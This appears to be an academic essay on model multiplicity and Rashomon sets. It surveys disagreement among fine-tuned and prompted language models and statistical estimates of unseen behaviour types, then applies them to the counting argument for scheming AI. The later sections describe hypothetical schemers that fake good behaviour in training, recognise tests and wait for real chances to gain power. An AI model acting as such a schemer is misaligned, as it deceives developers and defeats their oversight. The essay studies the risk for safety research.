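Researchers can avoid the question of volume by comparing trained models. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, study language models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications. They turn each row into short sentences, one per column, and fine-tune the model on a small number of labelled examples. Repeating this with other seeds gives models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions. They compare these models using discrepancy, pairwise disagreement and the range of predicted probabilities.

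One experiment used artificial data with two features, so each model's decisions could be drawn as a map. The models had similar loss and accuracy, but their maps contained scattered specks of the wrong class, in different places for each seed. Some specks lay deep inside regions where a model's predictions should have been confident. A confident prediction from one model may therefore change when a developer fine-tunes the model again.

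Training many copies of a language model is expensive, so Hamman and colleagues look for warning signs in a single one. For an input $x$, they draw $k$ points $x_i$ close to it in the model's internal representation of the text and compute

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|f(x)-f(x_i)\big|,$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. If the model gives 95% at $x$ but an average of 70% nearby, always below 95%, the score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. On six public data sets, including German credit records, this score predicted disagreement between fine-tuned models better than the model's confidence did. They also prove that a high score makes consistency very likely, under assumptions about how the fine-tuned models vary. The score can help a lender pick out applications for review, but it gives no idea of how many different models fine-tuning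 could produce.

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) generate variants without retraining by applying dropout to a finished network, drawing 5,000 variants for each dropout rate. The networks are copies that an attacker has built by querying someone else's model and training on its answers. On census data about whether people had moved house, low dropout rates gave an ambiguity between 40% and 100%, while discrepancy stayed close to zero, so each variant changed very few predictions but the 5,000 together could change nearly everyone's. On income data, a single variant could change up to 10% of predictions.

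Baltz and colleagues also find conflicting predictions on medical images and in language models that classify text by sentiment. Their figures for ambiguity partly reflect the large number of variants. All the variants lie close to one network, so they cover only part of what training from scratch could reach. Fine-tuning has the same limit because every run starts from the same pretrained model.

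### When one model gives different answers

A single language model can also give different answers to the same question when the form of the prompt changes. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight factual-accuracy benchmarks while varying the form of the prompt, for example by shuffling the answer options. They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy lead to different answers. In this setting, ambiguity is the share of questions whose answer depends on the prompt, and self-consistency is the chance that two random prompts lead to the same answer.

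GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters, averaged 29.0% accuracy on the medical questions in Med-HALT. Its accuracy varied by only about 0.4 percentage points between prompts, but its answers changed on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was right 20% of the time and its answers changed on only 23% of the questions. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that errors on Med-HALT are mostly random and errors on TruthfulQA mostly persistent. Rephrasing a question can expose a random error but not a persistent one.

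Tests of prompt multiplicity change the wording of a prompt but keep the model's weights fixed, so they do not count solutions. They do show that a comparison between two models needs several wordings. With only one, a developer might conclude that the models are of different kinds when they only react differently to that wording.

A single language model's answers can also vary because it normally draws them at random from the probabilities it computes. The same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Ganesh and colleagues avoid this by taking the answer option with the highest length-adjusted probability. This makes results repeatable, but it would hide a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers.

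Sampling many answers makes it possible to separate chance from differences between models. Let $p_m$ be the rate at which model $m$ refuses a certain request. Two answers from the same model differ with probability $2p_m(1-p_m)$. If $\bar p$ is the average rate, two answers from independently drawn models differ with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. On average, the second exceeds the first by

$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_m),$$

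which is zero only if all the models refuse at the same rate.

Suppose half of all answers are refusals. If every model refuses half the time, the models do not differ, and two answers differ 50% of the time whether or not they come from the same model. If instead half of the models always refuse and the others never do, two answers from the same model never differ, but answers from two independently drawn models still differ 50% of the time. A developer who pools the answers would see the same refusal rate in both cases.

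With 20 answers per model, the estimated refusal rate has a standard error of 11 points when the true rate is 50%. Identical models would therefore appear to refuse at quite different rates, and the developer has to subtract this noise before concluding that the models differ.

### Estimating the kinds that have not appeared

These measures could be part of a procedure for counting kinds of behaviour:

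1. Train models with the same recipe and different seeds, and keep those whose loss on held-back data is within the tolerance.
2. Choose the prompts, with several wordings of each, before looking at any answers.
3. Ask every model each version many times, and grade whether each answer shows the behaviour of interest.
4. Compute ambiguity and self-consistency across the models, and check that differences between models exceed the variation within each one.
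5. Put models into the same type if their rates on all the prompts differ by no more than chance would explain.
6. Count how often each type occurs, and estimate how many types have not appeared yet.

The first step resembles the method in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, which uses pools of 100 small networks. Language models are harder to grade than classifiers. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because grading free text usually requires a second language model, which makes its own mistakes.

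Ecologists have a method for the last step, because they too want to know how many species they have missed. Breiman's 100 networks reached 32 minima, but he did not report how often each occurred. Suppose 100 runs of a language model also show 32 types, of which $f_1 = 12$ occur once and $f_2 = 6$ occur twice. The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total is at least

$$32 + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 32 + \frac{144}{12} = 44.$$

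If a rare type turns up $\mu$ times on average in 100 runs, the probabilities that it appears zero times, once and twice are close to $e^{-\mu}$, $\mu e^{-\mu}$ and $\mu^2e^{-\mu}/2$. The square of the second probability, divided by twice the third, equals the first. So if all the types were equally common, the number of unseen types would be about $f_1^2/2f_2$. When some types are rarer than others, the true number is larger, so Chao's figure is a lower bound.

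A related formula, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next run will be of a new type as about $f_1/n$, or 12%. This is because any of the 100 runs could have come last, and the last run would have been new only if no other run shared its type, which is true of 12 of them. The standard error is about five points, so the chance could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 21%.

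Both estimates depend on how finely the developer divides models into types. If she calls two models different whenever they disagree on any answer, every run may be a separate type. Then $f_2$ is zero, Chao's formula fails, and the estimated chance of a new type is 100%. If she uses a few broad categories, she may find only one type and miss differences that matter. Under either approach, models that differ only on untested prompts count as the same.

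The formulas also need many runs. If ten runs all turn out alike, $f_1$ is zero, and so is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new type. But even if other types made up 26% of runs, ten runs would have a 5% chance of missing them all. With three runs, other types could make up 63% and have the same chance of being missed. Developers of the largest models, who can afford only a few runs, could therefore rule out very little this way. Even 1,000 runs would not reveal a low-loss solution that training practically never reaches.

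Mingard and colleagues come closest to applying this to training runs. They counted how often each labelling occurred in 10,000 to a million runs, which is the kind of data the formulas use. Their experiment with handwritten digits also provides a check on unseen types, because 2.3% of training runs ended in labellings that had not appeared among a million samples from the Gaussian process. The studies of language models described above measure disagreement but do not estimate what remains unseen.

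Methods for counting solutions have so far required networks small enough to train or sample thousands of times. The tools that researchers have used on models with billions of parameters describe one trained model or compare a few.

| Tool | What it counts or measures | Cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact listing | Every good model in a class | Seconds to minutes | Small decision trees and rule lists |
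| Local learning coefficient | How fast the volume around one solution shrinks | Many steps, each about as costly as a training step | Language model with 6.9 billion parameters |
| Local volume | The chance that random weights land near one network and behave like it | 100 to 3,000 random directions, no retraining | Language model with 31 million parameters |
| Guess and check | How random networks that fit the data behave | Rises exponentially with the number of training cases | Small image networks with up to 32 training images |
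| Wang–Landau sampling | The number of networks at each test accuracy | 274 to 645 hours on four to six graphics processors for 300 or 600 images | Image network with 151,862 two-valued weights |
| Repeated training | How often training produces each pattern of predictions | 10,000 to a million training runs | Small image and text networks |
| Comparing fine-tuned models | Disagreement between models with the same starting point | One fine-tuning run per model | The language models T0 and FLAN-T5 |
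| Dropout on a finished network | Disagreement between variants close to that network | 5,000 variants per dropout rate, no retraining | Language models that classify sentiment |
| Prompt ambiguity | How often one model's answer depends on the prompt | One answer per question and prompt | Language model with at least 20 billion parameters |
| Chao and Good–Turing estimates | Types of behaviour that training has not yet produced | Dozens to hundreds of training runs | Invented example only |

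## What such counts could show about scheming in AI systems

Counting solutions would matter most if some of the systems that do well in training were dangerous and the rest were not. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) describes how this could happen. An AI system might behave well because it has the goals its developer intended. Or it might be what he calls a schemer, which has other goals, understands that it is in training, and behaves well in order to gain power later. He put the chance at about 25% that a goal-directed system would be a schemer if it were somewhat more capable than humans, understood its situation and had been trained with the standard methods of the time.

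Both kinds of system would belong to the same Rashomon set, so the risk of scheming depends on which of them training would produce. One of the main arguments for expecting a schemer relies on counting.

### The counting argument

Suppose a developer rewards a system for collecting gold coins. In Carlsmith's account, a system that isn't scheming does well only if it wants the coins, wants something that nearly always comes with them, or wants the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long term, because it would collect the coins only as a way of getting through training. The argument then runs:

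1. Training selects a system that earns high reward.
2. A system that isn't scheming earns high reward only if it has one of a few specific goals.
3. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, provided that behaving well in training helps it achieve that goal later.
4. So most of the possible systems that earn high reward are schemers.
5. Nothing about training favours the others.
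6. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith isn't sure that a schemer could protect its goals by behaving well during training, since training might keep changing them anyway.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an earlier version of this argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022). He compares AI systems to people who follow the Bible. Some want exactly what God wants, and there is only one way to do that. Others have decided to obey the text, which they can do in several ways. Still others obey only because they fear punishment. They can care about anything, so there are far more possible people of this kind.

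Hubinger uses the count as a rough measure of simplicity, meaning the number of bits needed to specify a system. If a system with the intended goals takes ten more bits to specify than a schemer, schemers have an advantage of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one. He thinks developers might overcome that advantage, but that a gap of 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know how large the gap is.

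Carlsmith is hesitant to assume that nothing about training favours systems that don't scheme. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner may still choose a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Even a huge numerical advantage might not matter much. Suppose the goals that lead to scheming outnumber the rest by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and each step of training can halve the possibilities. Then 100 steps, a small part of a large training run, would cancel that advantage.

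He therefore gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, and nobody has a strong account of why it would avoid them, so we should take the possibility seriously. This version is harder to refute, but it doesn't give a definite probability.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 training problems right, and a typical one gets only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. By the counting argument, training should produce a function like that, but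 such networks do learn to solve new problems.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, gives every event a 50% chance. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version and put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

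Hubinger replied that his argument was never about functions. He said we should count programs or parameter settings, and that a simple function has far more of these than a complicated one. *From SLT to AIT* (2025), a mathematical essay, explains that if all programs have the same length, a function that needs only a short program leaves many bits unused. Each setting of the unused bits gives another program for the same function.

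In the addition example, suppose every program is 20,000 bits long and the instructions for adding take 1,000 bits. The other 19,000 bits can take any values, so 2^19,000 programs add correctly. A program that memorises the training problems has to store 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each, or about 14,200 bits. That leaves about 5,800 bits for everything the program does on other problems, so there are only about 2^5,800 memorising programs, counting every way of getting those other problems wrong. Programs that add outnumber them by about 2^13,200 to one, so a count over programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

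After GPT-5's release in 2025, Steven Byrnes applied this reply to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A program needs extra bits to specify helpfulness as its goal, so there are fewer such programs than programs that take their goal from whatever bits happen to come next. On this view, the counting argument and the argument from simplicity are the same argument.

If specifying the intended goal takes $g$ bits and the extra instructions for scheming take $s$ bits, schemers outnumber the other systems by

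$$2^{\,g-s} \text{ to one}.$$

With $g = 30$ and $s = 10$, that is about a million to one, and swapping the two values reverses the ratio. Hubinger thinks $s$ is close to zero, because a schemer would work out how to behave while it runs and would not need to store the answer in its weights. He also expects $g$ to grow as developers give systems more complicated goals. Carlsmith thinks $g$ may be small. Any capable system has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail, so giving it the intended goal may only take a pointer to something it already represents. He also expects a schemer's extra reasoning to take time and therefore reduce its reward, and guesses that this loss outweighs any advantage in simplicity.

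Belrose and Pope's objection therefore defeats a count over functions but not a count over programs. The corrected count depends on two numbers that nobody has measured, and Belrose and Pope doubt that $g$ has a definite value. They see no reason to expect a network to store its goal in a separate place, because training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separate parts.

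Another commenter on the essay pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a simple video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in only a few per cent of the training games corrected this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those games. Byrnes replied that this system could not have schemed. His argument applies only to systems able to reason that good behaviour in training will serve their goals, whatever those goals are. He accepts that if such systems are unrealistic, counting gives negligible evidence of danger.

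### Choosing what to count

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. It has no answer until somebody specifies how to draw the line. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two end points at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

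Similarly, the share of schemers may depend on whether one draws goals, programs or weights at random. The essay's author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how training works. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be very rare under almost any reasonable way of drawing. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that very few of the possible genomes that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily.

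For neural networks, volume in parameter space is closer to the real training process than a count of goals is, because training starts from random weights. Belrose has since helped develop a way to estimate this volume. Scherlis and Belrose think it "likely false" that training draws solutions exactly in proportion to their volume and their fit to the data. They endorse a weaker version, in which the proportionality holds between separate regions of low loss but not within each region.

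Even the weaker version may fail for some networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that networks whose randomly drawn weights fit the training data do worse on new data as they get wider, and better as they get deeper. They also proved that random drawing can do worse than ordinary training for wide networks, so volume alone cannot explain what training finds there. Pakman and colleagues found that the gap generally shrinks with more data, but the networks they studied were far too small to scheme.

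A count over programs also doesn't automatically carry over to a volume of weights. *From SLT to AIT* leaves open whether it does, and says the connection is likely to fail for some kinds of model. A family of polynomials, for instance, has parameters but probably doesn't favour short programs. Its author could not prove the connection even for transformers (the networks behind most language models) that write out their reasoning.

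### What each measure can test

| Claim in the argument | Measure that could test it | What the result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of system would do well in training | Ambiguity and discrepancy on new inputs | How likely each kind is |
| Most of these systems are schemers | Rashomon ratio or volume | Which systems are schemers |
| Nothing about training favours the others | Comparing volumes with how often training produces each solution | Whether results from small networks hold for large ones |
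| Training will probably produce a schemer | Rates of bad behaviour and self-consistency across training runs | Behaviour on inputs nobody tried |

A large Rashomon set or high ambiguity shows that the training data don't fully determine a model's behaviour, as in the stress tests by D'Amour and his colleagues. They conjectured that many successful applications have much larger Rashomon sets than the ones they examined, because developers make many choices besides the starting weights. But one model with different predictions is enough to raise ambiguity, so high ambiguity can't show that scheming is likely.

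The Rashomon ratio gives the chance that training produces a certain kind of system only if training samples solutions in the same proportions as the chosen prior. In principle, researchers could use guess and check to see how many of the networks that pass training would scheme. But as Peleg and Hein note, a random yes-or-no function fits $n$ training examples with probability $1/2^n$, which is about one in 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 examples. Random networks may do somewhat better or worse, but nobody could use this method to find a network capable of scheming.

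Self-consistency across real training runs comes closest to what a developer needs to know, because it reflects what training produces. But developers also need the rate of bad behaviour to interpret it. Two independent runs agree on a given prompt 90.5% of the time whether 5% or 95% of runs misbehave on it.

### When count and volume point opposite ways

Suppose a network has 100 parameters and a million schemers fit the training data, but only one solution with the intended goal does. Suppose also that the region around the intended solution is 20% wider in every direction than the region around each schemer. The intended solution's region then has about 83 million (1.2¹⁰⁰) times the volume of any one schemer's.

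| | Schemers | Intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Volume of each | 1 | 83 million |
| Total volume | 1 million | 83 million |
| Probability if every solution is equally likely | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Probability if training follows volume | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Counting solutions would put the probability of getting a schemer near 1, while measuring volume would put it near 0. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that many small regions can together have more volume than a large one, so measuring volume doesn't always favour the intended solution. With ten billion schemers instead of a million, the same volume calculation would put the probability of getting one at 99.2%.

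Training may also favor some regions more than their volume predicts, perhaps because they are easier to reach from the starting weights. In the example with a million schemers, if training were 1,000 times as likely per unit of volume to end in a schemer's region as in any other, the probability of a schemer would rise from 1.2% to 92%. A forecast therefore needs the number of solutions, the volume of each and how far training departs from volume.

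With a million parameters instead of 100, a region only 0.002% wider in every direction than each of a million schemers' regions would have nearly 500 times their combined volume. Existing estimates of volume are too rough to detect such a difference.

### Schemers that pass every test

Suppose a developer trains 100 systems, of which 60 have the intended goals and 40 are schemers, and all 100 pass every test. Ambiguity is zero and self-consistency is 100%. Sorting the systems by behaviour gives a single type, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new type is zero. The developer would get the same results if all or none of the systems were schemers.

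Economists call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data can only narrow it to a range. Parikh treats this as a special case of the Rashomon effect, in which the tolerance is zero and the multiplicity remains however much data there is. The share of schemers among systems that pass every test is such a quantity. The test results alone allow any value from 0% to 100%, and more tests of the same kind would not narrow the range.

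The pneumonia classifiers that relied on the type of scanner also seemed to work perfectly until somebody tested them at another hospital. A schemer is harder to expose because it would try to recognise tests and pass them. Hubinger suggests setting traps that look like real opportunities to misbehave. He expects this to catch some early schemers but to stop working as systems get better at recognising the traps. Training a system not to misbehave in them might only make it more cautious about when to misbehave.

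Schemers that sometimes make mistakes would be easier to find. If a schemer has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving itself away on each prompt, a test with 1,000 prompts exposes it about 10% of the time, and one with 30,000 about 95% of the time. A developer could then compare rates across training runs. This doesn't work for a schemer that gives itself away only when it has a real opportunity to gain power, since the developer can't safely offer it one.

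### How far the comparison with credit scoring goes

The tools could still settle part of the dispute without identifying any scheming model. Hubinger describes two ways training might work. In one, chance events during training determine the solution, and he cites McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs as evidence. In the other, training nearly always reaches the same simple solution, for which he cites Mingard and colleagues. He leaned slightly towards the second but expected scheming under both.

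Repeated training runs can show which account better fits a given kind of behaviour, and so whether a developer must inspect every new system from scratch.

Researchers can also use harmless properties, such as which of two rules a small network learns, to test whether training finds each kind of model in proportion to its volume in parameter space. A clear answer would strengthen or weaken the corrected counting argument, though it would leave the number of schemers unknown. A single training run that produced a scheming model would prove that the training recipe allows scheming, just as one conflicting credit model proves that a borrower's decision depends on the choice of model.

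Volume might distinguish models even when their behaviour doesn't. Scherlis and Belrose's badly generalising network had a smaller volume than a normal one, even on images where the two behaved alike. A schemer might also differ in volume from a system with the intended goals. To find out, researchers would have to create schemers deliberately and compare them with ordinary systems, but schemers that arose on their own might have different volumes.

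Credit scoring, however, differs from scheming in ways that affect the measurements. A lender can look up what each good model in a small class predicts for a given borrower, but nobody can determine a language model's goal from its outputs in the same way. A credit model also doesn't change its predictions because someone is auditing it, whereas a schemer would be in the Rashomon set because it had worked out what the developer wanted to see.

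Belrose and Pope's view of goals would remove one of these differences. They regard a goal as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, so measuring behaviour across a wide enough range of inputs would suffice. But even on their view, two systems with different goals behave differently in some possible situation, and the developer has to find that situation before the system meets it in use. A lender that doubts its model can make some loans and see who repays, but a developer can't test for scheming this way without giving the system a real opportunity to carry out its scheme.
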